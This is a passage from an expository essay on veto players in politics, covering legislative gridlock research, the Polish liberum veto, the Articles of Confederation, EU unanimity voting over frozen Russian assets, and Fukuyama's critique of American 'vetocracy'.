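Both pairs of countries average 14% inflation in both decades. A researcher who compared only the averages would conclude that federalism made no difference, even though it kept one country's inflation low and another's high.

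In Treisman's data, the federal countries where inflation stayed low were mostly rich, and those where it stayed high were mostly developing. His explanation is that federal structures locked in whatever monetary policy a country had adopted in the early post-war years. These vetoes resemble checks in the screening model that stop good and bad proposals at similar rates, since they blocked a worse budget in Switzerland and a better one in Italy.

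This is the strongest evidence that the harm a veto does depends on the policy it protects, but it is correlational. Federalism is only a rough stand-in for the number of veto players, since a province may have no say over interest rates. Wealth might also explain why rich federations kept prices steady, although it less easily explains why developing federations changed so little. A country whose institutions are old and settled for some other reason may have both many vetoes and slow-moving policy.

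Ganghof shows that findings also depend heavily on which vetoes researchers count. Published indexes include from two to ten types of veto and rank countries differently. One widely used index of constitutional structures adds up its items, so a country's seventh obstacle to legislation counts as much as its first. It also gives double weight to strong federalism and strong second chambers, which raises the scores of the United States and Switzerland, the two countries that best support the argument the index was designed to test. Ganghof warns that with so many indexes available, at least one is likely to correlate with whatever a researcher wants to explain.

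Policy can also change while the legislature is deadlocked. Tsebelis cites a study by Susanne Lohmann showing that Germany's central bank became more independent when opposing majorities controlled the two houses of parliament. Another study, by Jenna Bednar and colleagues, found that the European Court of Justice became less active once governments in the European Union could pass laws by qualified majority. Studies that count only statutes will therefore overstate policy stability in countries with many veto players.

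### Laws passed and problems left unsolved

The American debate about gridlock depends partly on what researchers count. In *Divided We Govern* (1991), David Mayhew listed 267 major laws that Congress passed between 1946 and 1990. He used journalists' end-of-year reviews to find laws that seemed important at the time, and policy specialists' later judgements to find those that proved important. Congress passed an average of 12.8 major laws per two-year term when one party held the presidency and both houses, and 11.7 when the parties shared control.

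In 1993 Sean Kelly narrowed Mayhew's list to the laws that both journalists and later specialists had considered important, and found that unified governments did pass more of them. Mayhew titled his reply "Let's Stick With the Longer List". The gap between unified and divided government depends on how important a law has to be to count.

Sarah Binder's *The Dynamics of Legislative Gridlock* (1999) raised a more basic problem, that a count of laws doesn't show how many laws the country needed. She used the *New York Times*'s unsigned editorials from 1947 to 1996 to list the issues on the national agenda, then calculated the share each Congress left unresolved. By this measure, divided government did make stalemate more likely, but differences within the legislature mattered at least as much, particularly the distance between the House and the Senate and the shortage of moderates. This fits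 Tsebelis's emphasis on the distance between players better than a comparison of unified and divided government does.

Suppose that a unified government faces 20 pressing issues and passes 13 major laws, while a divided government faces 30 and passes 12. Mayhew's method counts the laws, so the two look nearly equal. Binder's method measures the share of issues left unresolved, which is 35% for the unified government and 60% for the divided one. If the divided government had passed the same 12 laws but faced only 18 issues, it would have left 33% unresolved, slightly less than the unified government. Binder's comparison therefore depends on the size of the agenda as well as the number of laws passed.

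Binder's denominator also has problems. Editors at one newspaper chose the issues, and they may have written more about matters that politicians were already fighting over. An issue that everybody considered hopeless might never have appeared. Most importantly, her measure counts an issue as unresolved whether Congress rejected a good bill or a terrible one. A high score shows that little passed compared with what people were asking for, but not how many of the failures were false blocks.

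More recent figures point to less legislation. The Congress of 1947–48, which President Truman attacked for doing nothing, passed 906 public laws. The Congress of 2023–24, when the parties shared control, passed 274. Over the four Congresses from 2017 to 2024, the two under unified government passed 442 and 362, and the two under divided government passed 344 and 274. But these totals are a rough measure of policy change, because many laws do little more than name post offices, while others are often much longer than in the past, and one spending bill may contain dozens of measures that would once have passed separately.

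Binder's measure also shows stalemate increasing. In a 2014 update for the Brookings Institution, she reported that deadlock had at times reached about three-quarters of the most prominent issues. Stalemate can also occur when one party controls both Congress and the presidency. In autumn 2025, Republicans held the presidency and both houses, but a spending dispute shut down much of the federal government for 43 days because they needed some Democratic votes to overcome a filibuster in the Senate.

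### What stability is worth

Even if vetoes protect good and bad policies alike, they can help people who need to know what future policy will be. For example, a company might be considering a £100 million power station that should earn £10 million a year for 20 years. Once the station is built, a future government could win votes by cutting electricity prices until the profit disappears. If there is a 10% chance of this each year, the company can expect to earn only about £79 million in total, even before allowing for interest, and it won't build. If the chance is 2%, it can expect about £163 million. A veto player who makes the price cut harder to pass may therefore increase investment without ever using the veto.

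A government that can easily change the rules may sincerely promise not to and still have a good reason to change them later, so its promise is less credible than the same promise from a government that would struggle to break it. Economists call this the problem of credible commitment. Lenders to governments worry about it in both war and peace.

Witold Henisz's *The Institutional Environment for Economic Growth* (2000) tests whether such constraints help economies. His index of political constraints runs from 0 towards 1. In the simplest version, he places each branch of government at random on a line one unit long and calculates the average share of policies on the line that the branches could not agree to change, called the expected width of the core. This share is zero for a ruler who decides alone, a third for two players, a half for three and three-fifths for four, so each additional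 player adds less than the one before. Henisz then adjusts the scores for party control because, for example, a legislature constrains the president less when the president's party runs it.

Countries with higher scores tended to grow faster. Henisz's explanation was that frequent or arbitrary changes in taxes and regulation create uncertainty for investors. He acknowledged that the same constraints can prevent a government from correcting mistakes or responding to shocks, and he left the question of when flexibility is worth more than commitment to later research. Growth is also an indirect test of the theory, since richer and more stable countries may find it easier to keep constraints on their rulers.

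In *The Institutional Determinants of Economic Policy Outcomes*, Gary Cox and Mathew McCubbins (2001) described a trade-off between decisiveness, a state's ability to change policy, and resoluteness, its ability to keep a policy it has chosen. As the effective number of vetoes rises, a state becomes more resolute and less decisive. Their effective number is roughly the number of veto players left after applying Tsebelis's absorption rule.

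Tsebelis suggests softening the trade-off by using different numbers of veto players for different subjects. The United States has three veto players for ordinary laws, but lets an independent agency set monetary policy alone. Scandinavian countries added veto players for wages by requiring employers, unions and the government to agree. This approach helps only if the designers know in advance which subjects will need quick decisions.

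### Whether cooperation can deliver both

Tommasi, Scartascini and Stein (2010), in *Veto Players and Policy Trade-Offs*, dispute that there is a trade-off between credible policy and adaptable policy. They observed that Chile's policies were both more credible than Argentina's and better at adjusting to shocks. They argue that most veto player analysis treats each decision as if it were the last, whereas politicians know they will meet again and may be out of power when they do.

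Their first model has three parties, whose favourite policies form the corners of an equilateral triangle. A party's loss is the square of the distance between its favourite and the actual policy. The parties decide twice, and between the decisions a shock moves all three favourites by the same amount in the same direction. With two vetoes, two randomly chosen parties hold them each time and agree on the midpoint between their favourites. If each side of the triangle is 12 units long, the two parties with vetoes lose 36 each and the third loses 108.

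The two parties in power can also write their policy into something like a constitution or a treaty, which nobody can change next time. If they leave it open, each has a one-in-three chance of being excluded in the next round, and an expected loss of 60. If they lock it, each expects to lose 36 plus the average squared size of the shock, because the policy can no longer follow events. They will lock it whenever that average is below 24. If all three parties hold vetoes, none can be excluded, so they settle at the centre of the triangle, where each loses 48. Locking the policy would only add the loss from the shock, so three veto players, unlike two, always leave themselves free to adapt.

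The result depends partly on the simplifying assumption that the three parties always move to the new centre of their triangle, even if the old policy still lies inside it. But a policy inside the triangle is in the core, so one party would refuse the move. If the triangle's sides are 12 units long, the parties could never respond to a shock smaller than about 3.5 units. The argument still holds for some larger shocks, where three players could agree to move but two players who had locked their policy could not.

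In the second model, the parties divide a budget every year, forever. Suppose there are ten parties and a budget of 1, and each year a drought or other misfortune strikes one party's region. If the whole budget goes to that region, every party gains an extra 0.1. One party makes a proposal, and if any veto player rejects it, everyone gets nothing that year. The best policy is always to help the region in need. A selfish proposer would keep the money, and the parties would then permanently stop cooperating.

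Without cooperation, the money reaches the right region only when the proposer represents it, which is one year in ten. If cooperation ends, each party loses 0.09 every year afterwards. A selfish proposer has to bear its own loss and compensate the other veto players for theirs. With two veto players, cooperation holds if the parties value next year's benefits at about 83% or more of this year's, but with five the threshold falls to 67% because the proposer has to compensate four others. Here more vetoes produce policy that follows need and does not change with who is in charge.

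This shows that cooperation is possible, but selfishness remains a stable outcome of the same game. In the model, nobody gains from a rejected proposal, but in the cases that worry critics of gridlock, somebody usually prefers the status quo and will use a veto to keep it.

Tommasi and colleagues looked for the trade-off between stability and adaptability in data from many countries and did not find it. Countries that experts and businesses rated as having more stable policies were no worse at adapting. Countries with more veto players did not receive lower ratings for adaptability either, including in comparisons of about 130 countries that allowed for income, region and legal tradition. If anything, their ratings were higher. Such ratings could reflect a halo effect, since an expert who thinks a country is well run may rate it higher on everything.

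They therefore also used figures on government spending. They treated a country as adaptable if it avoided raising spending in booms and cutting it in slumps, and as stable if its discretionary spending varied little. Among 92 countries, the more stable ones also tended to be more adaptable, with a correlation of about 0.3. But with a full set of controls, the number of veto players had no significant relationship with adaptability. These results give no support to the claim that vetoes prevent governments from adapting, and only weak support to the claim that vetoes help them adapt.

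Part of the disagreement comes from definitions. For Tommasi and colleagues, policy is stable if it changes only in response to shocks, so a government that transforms its budget in a recession can be both stable and adaptable. Tsebelis would count that change as a sign of low stability. Drawing on employment policy in four European democracies, Johannes Lindvall argues that the number of parties in a coalition matters less than whether institutions let them commit to a package of reforms. Such packages can rest on bargains over time, which Tsebelis leaves out of his theory.

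## Unanimity rules in Poland, early America and the European Union

A unanimity rule makes every voter a veto player, so it leaves the smallest possible winset. In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock asked when people would still want such a rule. Poland, the early United States and the European Union have each used one, and in all three, people who wanted change eventually looked for ways around it.

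### Two costs of agreement

Buchanan and Tullock imagine a person choosing a voting rule before she knows who will be outvoted under it. In the chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, they say she should weigh two costs. External costs are what she expects to lose when other people make decisions against her wishes. These are highest if any one member can act for the whole group, as when each resident of a town can order repairs to his own street and have all the taxpayers pay for them. They fall as more people have to agree, and they reach zero under unanimity, because she can block any decision that would harm her. Decision-making costs are the time and effort of reaching agreement, which rise with the number who must agree, most steeply near unanimity.

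The best rule is the one with the lowest total cost. The table gives invented figures for a block of ten households, in pounds per household per year. If n households must agree, the external cost is (10 − n)² and the decision-making cost is 48/(11 − n).

| Households that must agree | External cost | Decision-making cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 | 4.8 | 85.8 |
| 5 | 25 | 8 | 33 |
| 6 | 16 | 9.6 | 25.6 |
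| 7 | 9 | 12 | 21 |
| 8 | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| 9 | 1 | 24 | 25 |
| 10 | 0 | 48 | 48 |

Here the households should require eight votes. If the external costs were thirty times as large, the total cost would be 54 with nine votes and 48 with unanimity, so unanimity would be better. Buchanan and Tullock therefore expect people to want something close to unanimity for decisions that could take away their property, and looser rules for ordinary public services. If only decision-making costs mattered, dictatorship would have the lowest cost.

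Decision-making costs rise so sharply near unanimity because of holdouts, people who withhold consent to get a better deal. Suppose a lift would cost each of the ten households £800 and be worth £2,000 to each, for a total gain of £12,000. If everyone must agree, any household can demand most of that £12,000 for its signature. If eight votes are enough, the others can do without a household that asks too much. In a later chapter, *The Costs of Decision-Making*, Buchanan and Tullock give the example of towns where a fifth of the nearby property owners can block a change to the zoning rules. Even a stubborn owner will usually accept reasonable compensation, because he cannot block the change unless others join him.

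Buchanan and Tullock count the value of bargains that never happen as part of the decision-making cost, so their second curve includes false blocks. They mostly have in mind people who want the project and are arguing over the price. But some people gain from the status quo, and under unanimity they need only one vote to keep it. Suppose the owner of a neighbouring building would lose £1,500 if the lift were built. Each household expects a net gain of £1,200, so he has to offer a little more than that for each vote. If six votes are needed to build the lift, he must buy five refusals for over £6,000, which is far more than he would lose. Under unanimity he needs only one, so the bribe is worth paying. The other nine households could outbid him, since they would gain £10,800 between them, but only if they know about the bribe and can raise the money.

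### The liberum veto

The Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth, formed in 1569, elected its kings, who could not make laws for the whole country without the parliament, called the Sejm. Nobles in local assemblies called sejmiks chose the Sejm's deputies and gave them instructions. In the University of Oxford's *When is a Parliament not a Parliament?*, the historian Robert Frost traces the Sejm's unanimity principle to this link with the sejmiks. A deputy spoke for his district, so outvoting him meant overriding it.

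The principle eventually became the liberum veto, the right of a single deputy to end a session and void its work. In 1652 the deputy Władysław Siciński objected to extending the Sejm beyond its usual six weeks. The presiding officer accepted the objection, and the deputies went home without passing any laws. Siciński had not vetoed a bill, so historians dispute whether this was a true liberum veto, but it set the precedent. In 1669 a deputy ended a session early, and in 1688 the Sejm broke up before electing a presiding officer.

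A deputy's veto usually held only if someone powerful backed it. Mindaugas Šapoka's *Liberum veto*, on ldkistorija.lt, describes how a protesting deputy would leave the hall, often with a group protecting him, while the majority searched the city for him and posted guards at the gates to stop him leaving. The Sejm might also fail to hear an objection from a minor district.

Of about 150 Sejms between 1573 and 1763, 53 passed no laws, and the veto caused 32 of these failures. The worst period was the reign of Augustus III, from 1733 to 1763, when only the Sejm of 1736 finished its business. Many of the vetoes served foreign governments. Prussia and France were each involved in seven disruptions between 1697 and 1763, and Russia sponsored eleven vetoes. Because its treasury was empty, the crown was poorly placed to outbid them.

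Malinowski (2019), in *Economic Consequences of State Failure*, tried to measure the economic cost of failed Sejms, using the gap in rye prices between cities as a measure of trade costs. Each extra day of a Sejm that finished its business was associated with a gap about 0.7% smaller the next year, or roughly 35% for a typical session of 50 days. He attributes this to laws that made taxes and measures more uniform. He also compared Polish cities with cities in the Holy Roman Empire, whose parliament sat permanently from 1663, and found that Polish markets became relatively less integrated after the 1660s. His strictest tests use only three pairs of Polish cities, and war devastated the country in the same period, although the result also appears in years of peace.

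Malinowski found that the vetoes were more common late in a king's reign, when a new election was approaching. They were not a response to bad harvests or high prices. The great landowners, or magnates, had insisted on the single-deputy veto to stop a plan to choose the next king while the old one was still alive. They feared that choosing a successor early would strengthen the monarchy.

Nobles could legally get round the rule by forming a confederation, a sworn league for an emergency, because a Sejm that met under one decided by majority. In 1764 the Czartoryski family tried to abolish the veto, but Russia threatened them with the troops it had sent to secure the election of its preferred king. Reformers still moved most tax and economic questions to majority voting. New treasury measures, including a review of customs and of rents from royal land, raised annual revenue from 8.5 million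 to 13 million zloty, according to Michał Rzeczycki in a review of Richard Butterwick's history of the Commonwealth. In 1768 a settlement made under Russian pressure protected the veto on the most important matters. A confederated Sejm abolished it in the constitution of 3 May 1791. Russia invaded the next year, and by 1795 Russia, Prussia and Austria had divided up what remained of the country.

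### How much the veto explains

Many historians treat the veto as a major cause of this collapse, but others put more weight on money, war and neighbours. The lecture *The Decline of Poland*, published by Saylor Academy, points out that the crown was short of revenue from 1572, long before anyone used the veto to break up a Sejm, and that wars then bankrupted it while stronger monarchies grew up around Poland. Mikołaj Dueholm, in *With Fire and Sword*, points to the lack of a professional army, overreliance on cavalry, poor funding, failed reforms and unchecked magnates. McKenna, in *Liberty's Double-Edged Sword*, blames leaders who cynically exploited liberties they should have defended. Šapoka doubts that abolishing the veto earlier would have saved the state, because the sejmiks could still have resisted whatever the Sejm passed.

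These explanations largely overlap with the veto. New taxes and a larger army both needed the Sejm's consent, so a rule that kept breaking up the Sejm made it harder to repair the treasury or the army. The wars of 1648–1667 did much of the damage before the practice took hold, so the veto can't explain how the Commonwealth became weak, but it does help explain why the country failed to recover in the following century. Russia was willing to threaten force to keep the rule, which suggests that its government thought so too.

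Majority voting did not protect Poland either. In October 1767 the Russian ambassador had three senators arrested, and the confederated Sejm, which decided by majority, then gave Russia everything it demanded. Another confederated Sejm ratified the second partition in 1793. A neighbour with an army close by can coerce a majority almost as easily as it can bribe one deputy.

The veto also had benefits. In *The unanimity rule and religious fractionalisation in the Polish-Lithuanian Republic* (2008), Dalibor Roháč argues that it secured religious freedom and domestic peace in a deeply divided country while much of Europe fought over religion. A model by the economists Weijia Li and Gérard Roland offers a possible explanation. In the model, only an individual veto against persecution removes the risk of violent conflict in a society with little cohesion, and the veto survives attempts at autocracy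 only if the ruler does not control the legislature's agenda. Buchanan and Tullock had argued that people in a divided community will insist on something near unanimity because they have the most to fear from being outvoted, but will also find agreement hardest to reach. Toleration nevertheless declined during the wars of the seventeenth century, when Poles came to associate Protestants and Orthodox Christians with the invaders.

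### The Articles of Confederation

The American states began with a milder rule than Poland's. Under the Articles of Confederation, which took effect in 1781, each of the thirteen states had one vote in Congress. Ordinary questions needed seven votes, while war, treaties, borrowing and spending needed nine. Amending the Articles required the consent of Congress and of all thirteen state legislatures.

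The Articles of Confederation themselves needed every state's approval, and Maryland held out for two years after the other twelve had ratified. It had no claim to land in the west and wanted the states that did, above all Virginia, to give theirs up. It ratified once they began to do so, and the western land became common property of the union. Most Americans probably gained from Maryland's holdout.

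Congress had no power to tax and relied on contributions that the states often failed to pay. In 1781 it proposed an amendment allowing it to collect a 5% duty on imports to repay war debts. Rhode Island, which depended on trade and did not want tax collectors it could not control, rejected the amendment in 1782. Virginia then withdrew its consent. In response, Congress proposed a more cautious version in 1783, with a duty that would expire after 25 years and collectors appointed by the states.

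By 1786 New York was the only state blocking the amendment. It collected its own duties on goods landed at its port, including goods bound for New Jersey and Connecticut, so its neighbours were helping to pay for its government. It agreed to the new duty only on conditions that Congress would not accept, and in 1787 its assembly refused to drop them. Changes to the amendment could not easily have satisfied New York, because it wanted to keep the money that the amendment would take away.

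Alexander Hamilton had argued for the duty in that assembly. Later the same year, in *The Federalist 22*, he compared Congress to a Polish diet that a single vote could stop. He was thinking of absences as well as formal vetoes. When only nine states had delegates present, any one of them could block a measure that needed nine votes, even Delaware or Rhode Island, which each had about a sixtieth of the country's people. He also warned that an ally wanting to keep the United States in a war would find it easier to bribe the minority needed to block a peace than to corrupt a majority.

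Hamilton wrote in *The Federalist 22* that people feel safe when a rule prevents anything improper, and forget how much good it may also prevent. This is compatible with his defence of the presidential veto in *The Federalist 73*, although he accepted there that the veto might block a few good laws. Two-thirds of each house can override a president, but under the Articles of Confederation the other states could not override Rhode Island when it refused to approve an amendment.

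Article VII of the Constitution, written in 1787, allowed the new government to begin once conventions in nine of the thirteen states had ratified, but only among the states that had done so. A state that refused could keep itself out, but it could no longer block the other twelve as it could under the Articles of Confederation. New Hampshire became the ninth state to ratify in June 1788, and Virginia and New York followed within weeks. Rhode Island, which had not sent delegates to the Constitutional Convention, held out until May 1790, when it ratified by 34 votes to 32 after the Senate had passed a bill to cut off trade with it.

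Letting nine states ratify the Constitution broke the amendment rule in the Articles of Confederation, which required unanimity. James Madison defended this in *The Federalist 40*, arguing that it was absurd to let one state decide the fate of twelve. The method worked because the nine could run a government without the others and could make it hard for them to stay out. It would not have helped Poland, where a reformed government could not have excluded its neighbours' clients. The Constitution kept a single-state veto in one case, since no state can lose its equal vote in the Senate without its consent.

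### The European Union

The six founders of the European Economic Community, the forerunner of the European Union, agreed in 1957 to move towards majority voting in the Council, where national ministers meet. Before a major extension of majority voting due in 1966, the French president Charles de Gaulle kept his ministers away from the Council for about six months. The governments ended the dispute with the Luxembourg compromise of January 1966. They promised to look for solutions acceptable to all when a country's very important interests were at stake. France added that talks should then continue until everyone agreed, but the other five did not accept this. The compromise did not amend the 1957 treaty, but for years ministers mostly avoided outvoting one another.

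The Single European Act, in force from 1987, let a qualified majority pass most of the laws needed to create a single market, though not those on taxation. A qualified majority now usually means 55% of member states with at least 65% of the EU's population, and at least four states must join to block a proposal. Unanimity remains the rule for taxes, for admitting new members, for the EU's long-term budget and for most foreign policy, including sanctions. The treaties allow governments to move some of these subjects to majority voting, but only by a unanimous decision, so a single government can block the change.

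Hungary under Viktor Orbán became the best-known user of these vetoes after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The EU still adopted nineteen packages of sanctions by the end of 2025, but some were weaker than most governments wanted. In 2022 Hungary obtained an exemption for pipeline oil and had the head of the Russian Orthodox Church removed from a sanctions list. Hungary could sometimes let a decision it disliked pass without voting for it, as in December 2023, when Orbán left the room while the other leaders agreed to open membership talks with Ukraine.

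The most important dispute concerned up to €210 billion of Russian state assets that the EU had frozen in 2022. The freeze lapsed every six months unless all 27 governments renewed it, so any one of them could release the money by refusing. This gave Hungary leverage and Russia an interest in Hungary's vote. On 11 December 2025 Ben Aris reported in *EU to indefinitely freeze Russia's frozen assets to dodge Hungarian veto* that governments were rushing through emergency legislation to avoid this. They used Article 122 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, a provision for economic emergencies that needs only a qualified majority. The next day 25 states voted for an indefinite freeze and two against, according to LaPresse's *Ukraine, EU countries give green light to indefinite freeze on Russian assets* (2025).

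The new regulation changed the status quo as well as the voting rule. The assets now stay frozen unless a majority agrees to end the freeze, whereas previously a single state could end it by withholding its vote.

The plan to lend Ukraine money backed by these assets ran into a different obstacle. Belgium, where most of them are held, feared that it would be liable if Russia sued. Leaders chose instead to borrow €90 billion jointly for Ukraine, although a majority might have been able to outvote Belgium. The old reluctance to overrule a country on a matter of great importance to it seems to have survived. The Max Planck Society's *Frozen assets* explains that the loan itself needed only a qualified majority, under Article 212 of the same treaty, but that governments first had to change the EU budget unanimously. Any one government could therefore still have stopped the loan.

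To get the agreement they needed, leaders exempted Hungary, Slovakia and the Czech Republic from the cost of guaranteeing the loan. The other states used enhanced cooperation, a procedure that lets at least nine members go ahead through the EU's institutions and binds only those who take part. Like Article VII, it prevents a reluctant state from blocking the others. But the states that stay out may still benefit, for example from a more secure Ukraine, so they have less reason to join than Rhode Island had.

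IEP Bocconi's *The European Council That Quietly Ended the Era of the National Veto* presents these decisions as proof that obstruction was no longer worthwhile, since Hungary and its allies chose not to use their vetoes. That explanation fits the loan better than the freeze, because two states voted against the freeze and had no veto over it under Article 122. The claim that the era of the national veto has ended is also too strong, because the treaties still require unanimity for new sanctions.

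Avoiding a veto in this way can cause legal and political problems. *From Security to Economics* (Verfassungsblog, 2025) argues that the indefinite freeze is really foreign policy, so adopting it by majority broke the treaties, and that this could make it harder to use the assets as security for the Ukraine loan. The Swedish Institute for European Policy Studies (SIEPS) warns that Article 122 allows little democratic control or transparency, and that the countries that opposed the freeze may retaliate by blocking other decisions that still need their consent.

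## Fukuyama's argument that too many vetoes cause political decay

The American political scientist Francis Fukuyama believes that the United States has drifted towards Poland's problem without adopting a unanimity rule, because so many people there can stop some part of what the government does. He calls this vetocracy, or government by veto, and made the case in 2014 in the *Foreign Affairs* essay "America in Decay" and the book *Political Order and Political Decay*. He argues that old institutions fail to adapt, interest groups entrench themselves in them, and distrust of officials leads Congress and the courts to take over the officials' work. Polarised parties then use every veto available, including against reform.

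In *The Decay of American Political Institutions*, Fukuyama (2013) uses "decay" to mean that a political process, or sometimes a single agency, has become dysfunctional, which is narrower than national decline.

### The Forest Service

His main example is the U.S. Forest Service, which manages the national forests. American parties handed out government jobs to their supporters until the Pendleton Act of 1883 began to introduce appointment by merit. In the early twentieth century the Forest Service's first head, Gifford Pinchot, hired university-trained foresters, gave them the single goal of using timber sustainably, and kept Congress out of routine decisions.

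In 1910 a fire in Idaho burned about three million acres and killed at least 85 people. After the outcry, the U.S. Forest Service turned increasingly to putting fires out. Its scientists did not understand that many western forests need regular small fires. Dead wood and dense growth built up, so later fires were larger. In the mid-1990s the agency officially began letting some fires burn, but by then many more people had built homes near the forests, and they lobbied for protection. Fukuyama says the government could spend $1 million to save a $100,000 house.

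The agency took on conservation as a third mission without dropping the other two. Each mission attracted its own outside supporters and internal faction, while Congress added conflicting instructions and opponents challenged decisions in court. During the 1990s the annual timber harvest fell from about 11 billion to three billion board feet. Fukuyama concludes that the agency declined because it lost the autonomy Pinchot had won.

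The agency's worst mistake, fire suppression, fits this conclusion badly because its experts adopted the policy when they had more autonomy than they have now. An outside check might have exposed the error sooner. The fall in logging is also ambiguous evidence, since Fukuyama himself attributes it partly to a public that had come to value forests for their own sake. A reviewer for City Journal, a magazine published by the free-market Manhattan Institute, finds Fukuyama's portrait of Pinchot too flattering, citing political scientist John DiIulio's argument that Pinchot politicised his office and lost his job partly through his own excesses. The case is better evidence that conflicting mandates damage an agency than that autonomy protects it from error.

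### From old institutions to blocked reform

Fukuyama takes the idea of decay from his teacher Samuel Huntington. In *Political Order in Changing Societies* (1968), Huntington described countries, many of them newly independent, where social groups entered politics faster than existing institutions could accommodate them. Fukuyama extends this to any institution that outlives the conditions it was built for. Such institutions fail to adapt because people cling to familiar ideas of how the world works and insiders defend the old rules that benefit them. This explanation is hard to dispute, but it applies to dictatorships as well as democracies, so it cannot show that vetoes are to blame.

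Fukuyama then turns to interest groups. American law treats a payment as a bribe only if both sides explicitly agree on an exchange, so a group can legally donate to a member of Congress, ask for nothing and wait for a favour. The number of firms with registered lobbyists rose from 175 in 1971 to about 2,500 a decade later. Fukuyama concedes that some scholars find no measurable shift in policy towards what lobbyists want, but he considers this implausible. He says Congress could have capped the size of banks with a short law after the 2008 financial crisis, but instead it passed the Dodd–Frank Act, which ran to hundreds of pages. He admits that nobody will find proof linking banks' donations to particular votes.

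The economist Mancur Olson gave a reason to expect such influence in *The Rise and Decline of Nations* (1982). Suppose a sugar tariff costs each of 100 million households $10 a year and brings each of 5,000 growers $160,000. The country loses $200 million a year overall, but no household will campaign over $10, while the growers can afford a permanent lobbying office in the capital. Olson argued that groups like the growers accumulate in peaceful, stable democracies until a war or revolution destroys them.

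Olson's leading example was Britain's long economic decline in the twentieth century. Fukuyama uses Britain's parliamentary system as his example of politics with very few veto points. He argues that lobbying individual members there achieves little because party leaders control their votes. But if Olson was right about Britain, interest groups can do great damage even where there are few vetoes, and removing American vetoes would not be enough to stop them.

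Fukuyama next points to distrust of officials. Americans had courts and elections before they had a professional bureaucracy, and he says they still rely on judges and legislators for work that ministries do elsewhere. In the 1960s and 1970s Congress passed more than two dozen major civil rights and environmental laws, but it left much of the enforcement to private lawsuits. Such suits rose from fewer than 100 a year in the late 1960s to more than 22,000 by the late 1990s. Congress also issues many instructions, including nearly 500 requirements for the Pentagon to report to it every year. As a result, the government becomes slow and expensive, which increases distrust and leads to demands for more checks.

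As evidence, Fukuyama cites polls in which the public most admires the institutions under the least direct democratic oversight, such as the military and NASA. But the military also has to write nearly 500 reports, so either heavy oversight has not ruined it or people admire it for other reasons.

Lawsuits, too, have sometimes been a way around veto players. Supporters of racial segregation controlled the Kansas school authorities' policy and could block change in Congress, so a private association went to court and won *Brown v. Board of Education* in 1954. Restricting the right to sue would also close this route.

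Polarisation makes this worse. In *Political Order and Political Decay*, the transcript of his book talk with Joanne Myers at the Carnegie Council that October, Fukuyama says that the two parties in Congress used to overlap, but that the most liberal Republican was now more conservative than the most conservative Democrat. European parliaments also have strongly ideological parties, but a majority there can usually govern. In Washington, the parties must work through two equal chambers, a separately elected president and powerful courts. A single senator can hold up an appointment, and about 60 ambassadors were then waiting.

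Any reform has to pass through the same veto points that cause the decay. Fukuyama thinks neither party wants to lose its donors, and that the usual American remedy, more participation and transparency, mostly gives organised activists another way to influence government. He therefore expects decay to continue until an outside shock forces change. As a precedent, he cites the Pendleton Act, which Congress passed only after a disappointed office-seeker had killed President Garfield.

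At the Carnegie Council, Fukuyama put the chance that Congress would lower the 35% corporate tax rate and abolish companies' special exemptions at "close to zero". In 2017 Republicans cut the rate to 21% without any Democratic votes, but they left many exemptions in place. Companies got the half of the reform that they wanted, which suggests that the number of vetoes mattered less than who had influence over them.

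### Gridlock, capture and kludgeocracy

Vetocracy lasts longer than ordinary gridlock, which may end at the next election, and it also affects how agencies carry out laws that have already passed. Counts of laws and unresolved issues, such as Mayhew's and Binder's, therefore cover only part of it. Fukuyama uses the word to criticize systems whose vetoes prevent necessary action, whereas Tsebelis treats having many veto players as neither good nor bad. People who disagree about which actions are necessary will also disagree about whether a country is a vetocracy.

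An interest group has captured part of government when officials or legislators serve the group instead of the public. This can happen under a ruler whom nobody can veto. Before 1789, for example, French kings sold the right to collect taxes, and buyers could pass it on to their heirs. Capture and excessive vetoes overlap in the American tax code, where companies first obtained exemptions through influence and then used vetoes to keep them.

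The political scientist Steven Teles uses the word "kludgeocracy" for another harm, which a count of blocked proposals would miss. A kludge is a clumsy patch that gets a machine working without fixing the underlying fault. Teles argues that the people at each veto point often act like toll collectors, letting a bill through in return for a concession. Suppose a bill would bring benefits worth 100, and six committee chairs each demand a change that reduces its value by 10. The bill passes, but it is worth only 40. The screening model leaves out this loss because in it every proposal either passes or fails. Fukuyama similarly describes the 2010 health-care law as a bill made monstrous by concessions to doctors, insurers and drug companies.

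Rules can also pile up without anyone negotiating over them. In *Why American Governments Can't Get Things Done*, Fukuyama gives the example of federal purchasing. Officials added some rules after corruption scandals and others to help small or minority-owned businesses, and losing bidders can appeal. Each rule has a reason, but together they make buying office furniture slower and more expensive than it is in a private company.

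### Four objections

The constitution that Fukuyama criticises has also allowed some very active governments. In the 1930s Democrats won huge majorities in Congress and passed the New Deal, which included Social Security and legal protection for trade unions. This fits his view that checks do less harm when one party dominates. The laws of 2021 and 2022 are harder to reconcile with his argument, because Democrats held only half the seats in the Senate. Congress still passed $1.9 trillion of pandemic relief, a $1.2 trillion infrastructure act, subsidies for semiconductor factories and the largest climate spending in American history.

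Two of these acts had support from both parties. The relief and climate acts passed on Democratic votes alone, through reconciliation, a budget procedure that a filibuster cannot stop. That December Fukuyama (2022), in *Vetocracy and Climate Adaptation*, still blamed vetocracy for the failure of environmental legislation. He can be right despite the new laws, because reconciliation covers only taxes and spending. Democrats could use it to subsidise wind farms, but not to rewrite the rules for approving power lines. The new laws show that Congress could still do large things, but the government may still struggle to build what Congress has paid for.

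Another objection is that polarisation causes the damage attributed to the constitution. As Tsebelis's theory predicts, more policies become impossible to change when the veto players move further apart, even if nobody gains a veto. A party governing alone could always change policy, but policy might swing from one extreme to the other whenever power changed hands. The constitution has barely changed since the 1980s, while the parties have moved apart, so polarisation better explains when the trouble grew. The vetoes explain why polarisation causes deadlock in Washington when it would cause sharp reversals in a system like Britain's.

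The remedy depends on which cause matters more. In The UnPopulist's *Does America Need a Deeper State to Save It?*, a debate published in January 2026, Fukuyama suggested replacing open party primaries, where activists dominate, or adopting proportional or ranked-choice voting. None of these changes would remove a veto, and proportional voting would probably bring more parties into Congress, which could mean more veto players as Tsebelis counts them.

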